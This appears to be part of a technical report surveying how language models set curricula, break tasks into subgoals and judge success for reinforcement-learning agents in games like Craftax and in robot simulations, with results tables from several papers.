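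### OMNI-EPIC: writing new environments as code

OMNI can only pick tasks that its environment allows. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, use a language model to write the environment as well. The method repeats a cycle:

1. The model reads a few related tasks from an archive of past successes and failures, then proposes a new one.
2. It writes Python code for the simulated world, the reward, the end of the episode and a separate test of success. If the code doesn't run, the model has up to five attempts to repair it.
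3. The model compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive, and the method discards the task if it isn't interestingly different.
4. An agent trains on the task, starting from the policy for the most similar task that an agent has already learned.
5. If training fails, the model revises the world or the reward. After a fixed number of failures, the task goes into the archive as unsolved.

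In one run with a simulated robot that could drive, turn and jump, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6. After one agent failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the pushing. After another agent failed an obstacle course, the language model proposed one with fewer obstacles. A language model can guess from the descriptions which part of a task was too hard, which a success rate of zero doesn't show.

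The count of 16 depends on success tests the model wrote. In a study with 50 participants, people's judgements matched those tests 72.7% of the time, so some of the successes may not be real. The researchers considered using a model that judges images instead, but found such models too inaccurate at the time.

Removing either the archive or the interest filter made the tasks less varied and reduced the number of solved tasks that were new and interesting. However, a language model judged which tasks were new and interesting, so this second measure is biased towards a method that already filters tasks in a similar way. Each task also had its own specialist agent, so the experiments don't test whether such a curriculum can produce one agent with many skills.

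### What practising a goal is worth

Whether a goal is interesting is only a rough guide to what the agent will gain from practising it. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, define the value of the next round of practice directly. In simplified notation, the value of practising goal m is

V(m) = w(m) Δ(m) + Σ w(m′) Δ(m′) + F(m)

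Each goal has an importance w. The three parts are:

- Direct progress, w(m) Δ(m), where Δ(m) is the expected change in the success rate on m itself.
- Effects on other goals, the sum of w(m′) Δ(m′) over every other goal m′. Learning to find trees, for instance, helps with any goal that needs wood.
- Effects on later learning, F(m), the weighted progress that the agent can expect from all future practice once it has practised m.

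Choosing goals by learning progress means estimating Δ(m) and ignoring everything else. This gives the best choice if all goals are equally important and practising one affects neither the other goals nor later learning. These conditions seldom hold when one neural network learns every goal. The estimate of Δ(m) is also imperfect because it is based on past progress, which may differ from what the agent would gain now.

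Measuring the missing parts would mean training the agent on each goal in turn and recording the effects on all the others, which would take a lot of compute. Pappalardo and colleagues ask a language model to predict these effects instead.

### Two graphs drawn before training

Before training begins, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash draws two graphs that connect the goals.

The learning-connectivity graph links goal s to goal t if the model predicts that improving at s will help the agent with t, either immediately or by making later practice on t more productive. The model evaluates every pair of goals five times, in different orders. The link's weight, C(s, t), is the fraction of those evaluations in which the model included the link.

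The feasibility graph records when a goal is ready for direct practice. For each goal, the model lists one to three others the agent should be able to achieve first, or marks the goal as learnable from scratch. Averaging the model's five attempts gives weights E(s, m) that add up to 1 for each goal m.

With the researchers' batch sizes, building the two graphs for 256 goals takes 480 queries, and the method doesn't need the model again during training. The prompts contain a long description of the game, including its recipes and creatures, so the graphs combine the model's commonsense prior with facts that the researchers supplied.

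The first graph gives each goal a downstream potential, an estimate of how much progress on it could help with other goals:

D(m) = Σₜ w(t) · maxₚ [κ^|p| × (product of C along p)]

Here p is a path of links from m to another goal t, and |p| is its number of links. The researchers use paths of at most two links and set κ to 0.3, so longer paths count for less. They count only the strongest path to each goal. They also exclude links to goals that the agent already achieves at least 90% of the time, because there is little left to gain from them.

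The second graph gives each goal a feasibility:

f(m) = E(scratch, m) + Σₛ E(s, m) P(s)

P(s) is the agent's current success rate on s. A goal's feasibility therefore rises as the agent masters the preparatory goals listed in the model's output, even if the agent has never achieved the goal itself.

The method combines these estimates into two scores, after rescaling w and D to make them comparable:

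- Progress score: √|LP(m)| × [w(m) + D(m)]
- Feasibility score: f(m) × [w(m) + D(m)], for goals with a success rate of at most 5%

The progress score determines 80% of the practice and the feasibility score 10%. The remaining 10% goes to goals picked at random.

### A chain of three goals

Suppose the only goal that matters is to have 64 pieces of wood, but the agent can also practise two other goals: having some wood and having 32 pieces. The model links "some wood" to "32 wood" in four of its five attempts, so that link has a weight of 0.8. It links "32 wood" to "64 wood" in all five, so that link has a weight of 1. These weights are invented for illustration.

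| | Some wood | 32 wood | 64 wood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Downstream potential at the start | 0.3² × 0.8 × 1 = 0.072 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 0 |
| Once the agent has mastered 32 wood | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Once it has mastered 64 wood | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Partway through training, learning progress might be 0.01 on "some wood", 0.04 on "32 wood" and zero on "64 wood". The progress scores of the first two are then in the ratio 0.0072 (√0.01 × 0.072) to 0.06 (√0.04 × 0.3), so about 89% of the practice that depends on this score goes to "32 wood".

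Without the graph, all three goals score zero, because the two easier ones have no importance of their own and the agent has made no progress on the third. The method then divides practice evenly among them.

Feasibility helps the agent get from the last subgoal to the goal itself. If the model lists "32 wood" as the only preparation for "64 wood", and the agent succeeds at "32 wood" 90% of the time, the feasibility of "64 wood" rises to 0.9. The agent then practises "64 wood" more, before it has ever succeeded at it.

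OMNI's filter would probably have rejected the intermediate goals in this example, because Zhang and colleagues counted collecting larger quantities of wood as boring. That makes sense if the aim is to learn many different skills, but for an agent that needs 64 pieces of wood, collecting 32 is valuable practice.

### The test on 256 goals

Pappalardo and colleagues tested the method in Craftax, an extended version of Crafter with nine floors, most of them underground. They wrote 256 goals, from having one piece of wood to defeating monsters on the lowest floor. The agent received a reward of 1 for achieving the current goal and nothing otherwise.

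In each of the first experiments, one goal was the target, and the other 255 were available for practice. The table shows success rates on three of the targets after about 1.5 billion steps, averaged over five runs.

| Target | With both graphs | Learning progress alone |
|---|---|---|
| Dungeon: reach the first underground floor | 44% | 2% |
| Wood: have 64 pieces of wood | 17% | 0% |
| Furnace: place a furnace | 79% | 0% |

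Both methods ended at a similar level on a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, but the agent with the graphs learned faster. An agent that practised only the target had no success on any of the four targets at the end of training.

Most of the benefit came from downstream potential. No method without it had any success on Wood or Furnace by the end. Feasibility often led to earlier improvement, but the early gains did not always last, and adding feasibility to downstream potential delayed learning on Furnace.

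The comparison puts learning progress at a disadvantage, because a method that gives all importance to the target cannot prioritise other goals that would prepare the agent for it. The researchers therefore also tried giving half of the importance to the target and spreading the rest over the other goals. Learning progress alone then improved on the skeleton, but was still slower than the method with graphs. It did worse on Dungeon and still failed on Wood and Furnace. Valuing other goals in general was not enough, so the agent needed some indication of which ones would help.

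The size of the gain is uncertain for two reasons. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points around the mean of 44% on Dungeon. The researchers also kept only the targets on which at least one method succeeded in trial runs, dropping "see an orc soldier" and "obtain a stone sword or better", and they included the trial runs in the final averages. The results therefore apply to goals already known to be learnable in the time available.

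### The shuffled graph

The graphs might help simply by concentrating practice on a few goals, whichever they are. To test this, Pappalardo and colleagues randomly reassigned the goals' names in the learning-connectivity graph and left the feasibility graph unchanged. The shuffled graph had the same shape and link weights, but its links no longer reflected the model's predictions about particular goals.

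Agents with the shuffled graph kept some of the benefit. In the successful runs, the researchers found that the shuffled graphs happened to give high downstream potential to useful goals, such as approaching the ladder down in the Dungeon runs and getting a wooden pickaxe in the Furnace runs. The result therefore doesn't show that the model's predictions matter less than the structure of the graph.

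The control therefore suggests that a graph, like ELLM's lists of goals, can contain many errors and still help if it directs practice to a few of the right goals. With five runs per target, chance strongly affects how often a shuffled graph helps, so the control can't measure precisely how much the model's knowledge contributes.

### Learning all the goals at once

When all 256 goals were equally important, the gains were smaller. The graphs sped up learning a little at first, but the agent that used only learning progress caught up by the end. About 94% of the goals that either agent achieved were also achieved by the other.

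The graphs helped more when the agent could use what it had learned for one goal while pursuing another. In this version, once the agent's success rate on a goal reached one third, it could call its behaviour for that goal as a subroutine lasting 32 steps. Its final average success rate was 31.3% with the graphs and 25.5% with learning progress alone. It had at least some success on 41.3% of the goals with the graphs and 31.6% without.

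A plausible reason for the difference is that preparation is more useful to an agent that can reuse it directly. When every goal counts, learning progress also leads to many useful goals without help, because practising an easy goal is useful in itself. The graphs help most when the target is remote and the goals leading to it have no value of their own.

The graphs leave out harmful effects, such as forgetting one skill while learning another. Training changes them only by removing links to mastered goals.

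### Changing the world to suit the agent

If a goal is too hard, another option is to make the world easier for a while. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) uses the open model Qwen3-235B to write code for practice levels in Craftax. The code can change a level's terrain, starting inventory, enemy strength and goal.

Each new level is a variation on an earlier one. The method considers levels that the agent completes at least half of the time, excluding any with a variation that the agent already completes at least 25% of the time. Among these, it favours levels with a high learnability score, p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. The score is highest when the agent succeeds half of the time. The language model then reads a description of the chosen level and the agent's results, and writes a new variation. In one case, the agent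 had become good at making iron armour in a level that provided workstations and materials, so the model wrote a version without them.

Training mixes these levels with the ordinary game, which always gets 20% of the steps. Completing a level's goal earns the agent a bonus of at least twice its average return in the ordinary game. Without the bonus, the agent collected easy rewards and ignored the goal, which made suitable levels look too hard.

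After 2 billion steps, agents trained this way had an average return of 48.55 in ordinary Craftax worlds they had not seen before. The best other method, which used the same learning algorithm without a curriculum, reached 41.59. The difference was larger for difficult achievements:

| Achievement | Dreaming in Code | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Make iron armour | 47% | 15% |
| Reach the second underground floor | 32% | 9% |
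| Defeat a gnome warrior | 15% | 0% |
| Defeat a gnome archer | 11% | 0% |

The researchers then removed or replaced parts of the method. The full method's figure comes from eight runs and the others from five.

| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| Full method | 48.55 |
| Random choice of the level to vary | 46.44 |
| Smaller language model (80 billion parameters) | 45.88 |
| Smaller language model (30 billion parameters) | 44.38 |
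| Model chooses goals but can't change the world | 42.82 |
| Model sees neither earlier levels nor the agent's results | 41.12 |

Choosing goals without changing the world gave only a small improvement over training with no curriculum. Pappalardo and colleagues got large gains from goal choice alone, but on different tasks. Mitsides and colleagues kept the game's own rewards for early achievements, so their agents already had an incentive to learn the basics. For the later stages, an easier world gave the agents practice in situations they would otherwise rarely have survived long enough to reach.

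In the last row of the table, the model had no information about the agent, and the generated levels were no better than ordinary play.

Learnability can remain high in a level whose outcome depends on chance, because the success rate can stay near 50% forever even though there is nothing to learn. Learning progress would be close to zero in such a level, and Mitsides and colleagues suggest adding it to the score.

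### Choosing the next task from a video

A success rate also doesn't measure how close a failed attempt came to succeeding. *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) describes a team of agents in the strategy game StarCraft that never won a battle. A recording showed the team destroying most of its opponents before losing to the last one. A model that analyses video chose to continue with the same task, and the win rate rose to about 80%.

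Their method, VIP, repeats this process throughout training. After each stage, a small open model, VideoLLaMa2-7B, picks the next task. It receives a recording of one battle, the win rate and a list of earlier tasks. Each curriculum has 16 tasks, with 10 million steps per task. The researchers then trained the agents for another 10 million steps on each of three battles that no curriculum had included. The table shows average win rates over five runs.

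| Curriculum | 10 marines against 11 | 3 stalkers against 4 zealots | 3 stalkers and 5 zealots on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIP, with video | 53% | 84% | 76% |
| VIP, text only | 51% | 0% | 21% |
| Random tasks | 49% | 0% | 59% |
| No curriculum | 40% | 4% | 16% |
| Tasks chosen by a numerical score (better of two) | 4% | 0% | 3% |

The clearest gain is in the second battle, where every other method almost always lost. Video made little difference in the first battle, and the confidence intervals for VIP and random tasks overlap in the third. The text-only version received only the win rate and the list of earlier tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether a detailed written account of the battle would have worked as well as a video.

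VIP did not always beat careful tuning either. Agents trained without a curriculum, using settings from an earlier search through about 1,700 combinations, did better than VIP in two of the three battles. For a single battle, that search used about 100 times as many steps as a VIP curriculum.

### SIMA 2: setting tasks and scoring the attempts

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) extended the use of a model to both setting tasks and scoring the agent's attempts. The agent, built by Google DeepMind, plays three-dimensional games from the screen image with a keyboard and mouse. It is a version of the Gemini model trained further on gameplay. Without this further training, the larger Gemini Pro completed only 7% of the tasks in the games used for training.

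SIMA 2 uses Gemini in two further ways to improve in a new game. Gemini sets tasks that should be achievable from the current situation, and can focus on skills where the agent's scores are low. It also scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts. The researchers adjusted the scoring instructions to agree with people's preferences on a small set of videos.

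The SIMA 2 team first tested the scoring without the task setter, on a fixed list of tasks in ASKA, a survival game that the agent had not trained on. The agent initially succeeded on less than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds of training, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average exceeded that of people with at least several hours' experience of the game. But the same model scored the attempts in both training and testing, so part of the improvement could come from learning what that model rewards.

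The test of the full system provides more independent evidence. The agent learned to use ASKA's unfamiliar crafting menu while Gemini set its tasks. People then instructed it step by step, and it progressed much further than the original SIMA 2, building a shelter within an hour. The researchers did not compare Gemini's tasks with random ones or with a curriculum based on learning progress, so it is unclear how much the choice of tasks contributed.

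They also trained the agent in city scenes produced by Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds, using the same scoring method. The agent improved on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes, such as finding a red mushroom.

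## Breaking one task into ordered subgoals

A curriculum determines what an agent practises over its training. Within each attempt at a long task, the agent also has to complete steps in order, such as getting a key before opening a locked door. Breaking a task into subgoals is called task decomposition. A language model can supply the subgoals as a list, a graph or a program, or one at a time.

### Four forms of decomposition

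Suppose a small maze contains a red key, a blue key, a locked door and an exit behind the door. Only the blue key fits the lock.

- Full list. Before the episode, the model writes "fetch the blue key, open the door, reach the exit". The agent moves to the next item when it finishes the current one. The model has to get every step right in advance.
- Next subgoal. The model first outputs only "fetch the blue key". Once the agent has it, the model reads a new description of the scene and outputs "open the door". Each answer is easier, but the method needs a query at every stage and a captioner that reports what has changed.
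- Graph. The model suggests several routes, such as one through each key, and the agent finds out which of them work. One good route is enough, but testing the others uses up experience.
- Program. The model writes rules once. If the door is open, go to the exit. Otherwise, if the agent has the blue key, open the door. Otherwise, fetch the blue key. The rules cost almost nothing to run, but the model has to foresee every situation that matters.

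Now suppose the model picks the red key by mistake. With a full list, the agent fetches the red key and then fails to open the door. It never advances to "reach the exit", so one early error makes two correct steps useless. If the error had been in the last step, the agent would still have learned to get through the door.

The other forms fail differently. A model that chooses one subgoal at a time can switch to the blue key if it is queried again when the agent gets stuck. With a graph, the agent abandons the red route. A program repeats the mistake in every maze until someone corrects it, but it handles accidents better than a list does. If the agent drops the key, the program's rules send it back to pick it up, whereas an agent following a list has already moved on to the next subgoal.

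Longer lists of steps are also more likely to contain an error. If each step is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, a three-step list is fully correct 73% of the time and a ten-step list only 35%.

Some methods combine planning in advance with replanning. In Zhang, Sun and Chirikjian's *Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, GPT-4 lists the subgoals once, and a second model replans the actions for the current subgoal at every step. In one example, an agent has to turn on a television when both of its hands are full. A plan written far in advance can easily leave out the step of freeing a hand.

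### LgTS: several routes and a teacher

In *LgTS*, Shukla, Gao and colleagues (2024) used the graph form on nearly the same task. In their maze, either key opens the door, and the agent has to avoid lava. They gave Llama 2, an open model, a prompt listing the objects, three kinds of fact about them ("at", "holding" and "unlocked"), the start and the goal, and asked for four different routes.

Two of the four routes in the published example are sound, one through each key. Another goes to the door without a key, and the last goes from the second key to the exit without unlocking the door. LgTS merges the four routes into a graph with subgoals as nodes and the steps between them as edges, and two of the seven edges are wrong.

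The agent learns a separate policy for each edge, and a simple algorithm called the teacher decides which edge to practise. The teacher keeps a score for each available edge e:

Q(e) ← αg + (1 − α)Q(e)

Here g is the agent's average return in its latest practice on that edge, and α sets the size of the update. The teacher usually picks the edge with the highest score, but sometimes a random one, for a short period of practice. It therefore favours edges where the agent does well, whereas a teacher using learning progress would favour edges where the agent's performance is changing fastest.

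At first, the agent can practise three edges: to the first key, to the second key and straight to the door. Once it reliably fetches the second key, the teacher adds the edges that start there. Once it can also open the door, the teacher drops the other routes to the door. A wrong edge wastes only the practice the agent did on it before the teacher dropped it.

The table shows averages over ten runs. For comparison, the researchers gave the same teacher a correct graph.

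| Test | Steps with Llama 2's graph (millions) | Success | Steps with the correct graph (millions) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door | 3.98 | 92% | 2.67 | 94% |
| With irrelevant objects, such as an apple | 4.64 | 84% | 3.21 | 90% |
| With synonyms in the prompt, such as "gate" for "door" | 4.87 | 81% | 2.67 | 94% |
| Search and rescue | 11.3 | 76% | 8.61 | 87% |

In the search-and-rescue task, the agent had to unlock a door, fetch an extinguisher, put out a fire and find survivors.

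In the key-and-door task, no method other than LgTS succeeded more than 5% of the time, even after 50 million steps. The other methods included learning from scratch, a teacher without a graph, and extra reward for progress through either graph. Each of them trained a single policy for the whole task, while LgTS trained one per edge, so its lead combines the benefits of subgoals and separate policies. The comparison with the correct graph is more informative. Llama 2's errors made LgTS take about 49% more steps in the basic task.

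A harder version of the rescue task added debris that the agent had to move. Llama 2 also applied "moving" to the door and the extinguisher, and its graph was 7.3 edits away from the correct one. Using GPT-4 instead reduced the distance to 5.1. Telling Llama 2 which facts could apply to which objects reduced it to 4.6, so adding this small amount of human knowledge helped at least as much as switching to the stronger model.

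People also supplied the list of objects, the vocabulary of facts, and a function that reports which facts are true at any moment. Without that function, the agent could not tell when it had reached a subgoal.

### Words as Beacons: a full list for every episode

Ruiz-Gonzalez, Andres and colleagues (2024), in *Words as Beacons*, tested full lists in six environments from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds whose layout changes every episode. The language model gets a map of the whole level, while the agent sees only the 7 × 7 area in front of it. The agent receives the current subgoal in one of three formats:

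- Position: how far away the target is in each direction.
- Object: three numbers for the target's type, colour and state, such as a locked yellow door.
- Text: a vector of 384 numbers that represents a sentence such as "Go to the key".

The researchers had three open models write subgoal lists for 1,000 levels of each environment and compared them with the correct lists. The table shows the results for objects. The first figure in each cell is the share of individual subgoals that were correct, and the second is the share of lists with no errors.

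| Environment | Subgoals per list | Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | Qwen1.5 (72 billion) | DeepSeek Coder (33 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 2 | 93.0% / 87.1% | 55.9% / 28.6% | 25.7% / 2.1% |
| Four rooms | 4 | 54.8% / 16.6% | 35.2% / 3.8% | 16.3% / 0.7% |
| Key corridor, small | 3 | 98.5% / 96.3% | 99.6% / 99.3% | 90.6% / 77.0% |
| Key corridor, large | 3 | 93.2% / 80.6% | 95.9% / 89.5% | 76.2% / 53.6% |
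| Maze with a hidden key | 3 | 98.8% / 98.6% | 74.2% / 56.1% | 73.9% / 45.2% |
| The same maze with a blocked door | 4 | 48.6% / 0% | 48.2% / 0.1% | 51.8% / 1.4% |

Llama 3 was almost as accurate with positions as with objects. DeepSeek Coder was much worse with positions in the last four environments, getting only 33% of positions right in the small key corridor.

The last row shows that errors are not always independent. If they were, Llama 3 would have written about 56 perfect lists in 1,000. It wrote none, so it probably repeated the same kind of mistake across levels. In the four rooms, its errors clustered in some of the lists, and it wrote 166 perfect ones instead of the 90 or so expected if errors were independent.

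Training takes many thousands of episodes, and querying a large model in each would be slow and expensive. For subgoals given as positions or objects, the researchers replaced the model with a statistical stand-in that takes the correct subgoal and sometimes swaps it for another object or a nearby position, at the error rates measured for the model. This required someone to supply the correct subgoals for every level. For subgoals given as text, which is harder to imitate, the agents trained on the model's actual answers, but only in the levels used for the measurements.

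The format of the subgoals mattered more than the choice of language model. Agents learned better from subgoals given as objects than from those given as positions, especially in complex environments. In the large key corridor, agents struggled to learn even from perfect positions because walls often blocked the direct path. Text subgoals were also harder to learn from, since their vectors are large and the model can word the same subgoal in many ways.

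In the large key corridor, agents trained best with DeepSeek Coder's subgoal lists, although these were the least accurate. The researchers suggest that some of the wrong subgoals were closer to the agent than the right ones, so it was rewarded early for following subgoals.

The agent earned a bonus for reaching each subgoal, and a larger one for reaching it quickly. Agents that could see the subgoals but got no bonus learned in only two of the easier environments. Agents that got the bonus without seeing the subgoals learned about as well as those that had both. An agent trained with only the bonus doesn't need the language model after training.

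In the paper's headline result, agents learned in 30 to 200 times fewer steps than with AMIGo and L-AMIGo, two earlier methods in which a teacher network learns from scratch which goals to set. The comparison covers MiniGrid tasks, but the paper doesn't give the step counts or name the task with the factor of 200. Unlike those teachers, the stand-in starts from correct answers. The prompts also explained the map symbols and reminded the model that locked doors need keys. The result is therefore a poor guide to how much experience a language model saves by itself.

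### SGRL: a program that sets priorities

With a program that sets the goals, there is no need to query the language model in every episode or to use a stand-in for it. SGRL uses three prioritised goals, which makes the order less strict than in a list. Qi and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 design the program's structure, write the code, and then review and correct it.

The priorities let the agent begin working towards a distant goal before it has finished the earlier ones. Fairly early in training, the full method gave a small weight to collecting a diamond. Without priorities, the program did not set the diamond as a goal until after 9 million steps.

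To steer the agent, DeepSeek-V3 selects which of the game's 17 actions are relevant to each goal. For "mine iron", it selects the four movement actions and "do". The method stores each selection for reuse and permits any action selected for at least one of the three current goals.

Strict pruning is risky because the model may leave out an action the agent needs. SGRL therefore allows each excluded action with a probability that changes during training. The probability starts at 1, falls to 0 by 40% of the way through, and returns to 1 by 80%. The agent explores freely at first, follows the model's advice most closely in the middle, and finishes without restrictions.

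Early on, the schedule made little difference compared with strict pruning. After 5 million steps in Craftax-Classic, agents scored 34.2 with strict pruning throughout, 33.8 with the schedule and 30.9 without pruning. After 10 million steps, agents with strict pruning scored 38.5, less than those with the schedule or without pruning. Advice that speeds up early learning can hold an agent back later if the agent cannot depart from it.

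The program also saves time. SGRL ran at 1,850 game steps per second, compared with 90 for ELLM, even though ELLM queries its language model infrequently. AdaRefiner, which uses a second language model to improve the prompts, ran at 30. PPO, which uses no language model, ran at 13,530, so SGRL's goals still slow training by a factor of about seven.

In the original Crafter, SGRL scored 30.5 after 5 million steps, compared with 28.2 for AdaRefiner and 18.5 for PPO. DLLM's score of about 38 isn't directly comparable because DLLM builds on a different learning algorithm.

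People supplied much of the decomposition in the prompt, which listed all 22 achievements and each tool's requirements, and specified separate parts to handle survival, crafting, resources and achievements. DeepSeek-R1 mainly had to turn those rules into working code, which is a weaker test of its commonsense prior than ELLM's open-ended questions.

### LEACL: when the subgoals are still too hard

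A decomposition helps only if the agent can get from each subgoal to the next. Heravi, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *LEACL*, tested this with a simulated robot arm on five tasks from LIBERO, a set of household manipulation tasks. Their method has three stages:

1. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, breaks the task into subtasks. A second query translates each into a formal description, such as "the drawer is open by more than 0.3 metres".
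2. For each subtask, the model writes code that can vary its details, such as where the cabinet stands and how far the drawer has to open. It also orders sample settings from easy to hard.
3. A standard curriculum algorithm picks which version to practise. The agent gets a reward of 1 for completing it and nothing otherwise.

The table shows final success rates, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Reward only at the end | Subtasks only | Subtasks and expert-written rewards | Curriculum by experts | LEACL |
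|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the bottom drawer | 0% | 0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Put the bowl on the plate | 0% | 11.8% | 71.0% | 96.0% | 90.7% |
| Put the ketchup in the basket | 0% | 0% | 29.8% | 86.3% | 89.4% |
| Turn on the stove and put the pot on it | 0% | 8.2% | 21.1% | 79.7% | 60.6% |
| Put the mug in the microwave and close it | 0% | 0% | 0% | 89.0% | 75.9% |

The "subtasks only" column is the most informative because experts wrote those subtasks, which should have been at least as good as a language model's. The agents still failed almost completely. (For the bowl, the paper's text gives 32.8% and its results table gives 11.8%, but the conclusion is the same.) An arm that has reached the drawer still has to grasp the handle, and random movements almost never do that. As in the twelve-action example, the longest gap between subgoals determines how hard the task is. LEACL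 narrows the gaps by having the agent practise easier versions of each subtask.

The expert-written rewards gave credit for partial progress within a subtask. They worked well for the drawer task but poorly for longer tasks, where agents often made sloppy progress without meeting every condition for success. Results also varied widely, with a 95% confidence interval of 29.8% plus or minus 50.6 points for the ketchup task. The researchers wrote these rewards themselves as a substitute for rewards written by a language model, which they did not test.

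The experts' curriculum outperformed LEACL on three tasks, and the differences on the other two were negligible or within the margin of error. The experts needed several attempts to design their curriculum, while GPT-4o mini needed no correction from people. However, it chose from a vocabulary of conditions that people had written, which the researchers had extended to let conditions specify how far a drawer should open. Heravi and colleagues call this dependence on human-written conditions a major limitation. The table also includes only results from the end of training, so we can't tell from it how much experience LEACL saved.

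### Good subgoals and poor overall behaviour

An agent can complete every subgoal efficiently and still take a poor route. Suppose either of two keys opens a door. One is 3 steps from the agent and 20 from the door, and the other is 6 steps from the agent and 8 from the door. An agent that fetches a key as fast as possible takes the first and reaches the door in 23 steps, although using the second would take only 14. LgTS can end up with such a detour because its teacher drops the alternatives once one route works. Shukla and colleagues accept this because they wanted to find a reliable route with little practice, not the best one.

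Chance events cause a further problem. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, compare two ways of using the same subgoals. In semi-Markov execution, the upper level picks a subgoal and waits until the lower level finishes it. In Markov execution, it can pick a new one at every step. Their analysis covers hierarchical control in general, with any number of levels, and doesn't involve language models.

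In their example, an agent crosses a grid by one of two corridors, and each subgoal is a cell five steps away. The left corridor takes 12 steps and the right one 14, but in certain cells the agent has a 50% chance of an extra jump. On the left, a jump can carry the agent past its subgoal. If it must still reach that subgoal, it turns back and needs 12 steps in total, but if it can choose a new one, it carries on and needs only 10.

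On the right, a jump covers almost the whole corridor. An agent that has to finish its subgoal walks back and loses that progress, while an agent that can choose again keeps it and, when no jump comes, can step back and try again. The table shows the average number of steps.

| | Finishes each subgoal | Can choose again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Best upper level for finishing each subgoal | 12 | 11 |
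| Best upper level for choosing again | 14 | 8 |

Letting the trained agent reconsider cuts the number of steps from 12 to 11, and training its upper level with reconsidering allowed cuts it to 8. Liu and Jing prove that with two levels, these two changes never make the result worse if the lower level stays fixed and each upper level is the best for its way of working. With more levels, reconsidering can do harm, because a lower level may pursue a reward that conflicts with the aim of the level above it.

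Another experiment used a grid of four rooms, where a third of the agent's moves went to a randomly chosen neighbouring cell. With eight learned skills, agents needed 28.9 steps on average when they finished each skill, 23.4 when they could switch partway through, and 16.8 when training had also prepared them to switch. Allowing a simulated four-legged robot to switch raised its success rate at reaching a target from 49% to 72% in a version of the task with random events, but only from 92% to 94% in the ordinary version. Finishing every subgoal therefore hurts performance most where chance often changes which subgoal is best.

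Agents that could switch at any step from the start of training did badly in the four rooms, because they lost the long stretches of coherent behaviour that make subgoals useful for exploration. Liu and Jing got their best results there by having agents finish each skill while gathering experience, but learn from that experience as if they could switch at any step. If a language model writes only one list of subgoals per episode, the agent has nothing to switch to, but a program like SGRL's can supply new subgoals at every step without querying the model again.

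## Rewarding the agent for reaching a subgoal

An agent can learn from a list of subgoals only if something detects when it has reached one and gives it a reward. The detector can miss a success or report one that never happened. Even with a perfect detector, a badly designed reward can favor repeating a subgoal forever over finishing the task.

### Text, code and images

The methods in this report detect success in one of three ways:

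- Matching text. ELLM does this with event captions, which allows freely worded goals but confuses events that have similar descriptions.
- Checking code. A program tests a condition such as "the agent is carrying the key". This is fast and gives consistent answers, but it needs the simulator's internal state or reliable sensors. People usually write the conditions, though in OMNI-EPIC and the multi-agent method SAMA a language model writes them.
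- Judging images. A vision-language model, which processes both pictures and text, compares camera images with the subgoal. This needs no access to the simulator, but the model can misread what it sees.

Code that checks an agent's progress can be exact and still test the wrong thing. *Skill-Latent Rewards* (Shoaeinaeini and Harrison, 2026) describes a program that labels an agent's current subgoal in a maze with a key and a door. The program gives the label "pick up the key" whenever the agent isn't holding the key. If the agent opens the door and then drops the key, the label therefore goes back to "pick up the key", although the agent only has to walk to the exit. An image model trained on the program's labels labeled this case correctly.

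The simplest image detectors measure similarity, as ELLM does with text. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) identifies two weaknesses in this approach. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share most of their words, so they get similar vectors despite their different outcomes. Similarity scores also largely ignore whether steps are complete and in order, so an agent told to pick up a tool and fix a machine may earn a high reward for just picking up the tool. In the paper's tests, detectors still gave high scores after the researchers negated the instruction, reversed the recording or removed half of it.

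A larger model can instead answer a question about a video of the attempt. *VLAW* (2026) found that Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model of this kind, said "yes" too readily when asked whether a robot had succeeded. *VLAW* therefore counts an attempt as a success only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. On 40 hand-labelled attempts, this greatly reduced the number of false successes.

### How accurate a judge has to be

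*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 robot videos. Each model rated the outcome from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete success). GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69 points on average, GPT-5 by 0.81 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model specialised for robotics, by 0.91. The paper's own model, RoboReward 8B, had the lowest average error, 0.67.

Most robot recordings show successes, so the researchers had to create failures to train the model. They paired videos with instructions the robot had not carried out, or cut the videos short. They created much of the test set the same way, which favours their model. On 1,000 videos of real attempts scored by people, its lead over the same model without the extra training was smaller, at 0.77 to 0.85.

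They then used two of the judges to train a real robot arm. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

A quarter-point difference in average error was associated with a 40-percentage-point difference on the first task. More accurate judges also produced better robots in simulation, with a correlation of 0.83. The models date from 2025, so current ones may well be more accurate, but the results suggest that moderate errors by a judge can cancel most of the benefit of training.

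### False positives and false negatives

A false positive rewards the agent for something it did not achieve, and a false negative gives no reward for a success. An average error doesn't distinguish between the two. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) compared their effects by randomly corrupting a correct reward. Learning got sharply worse as the rate of false positives rose, while false negatives did much less harm.

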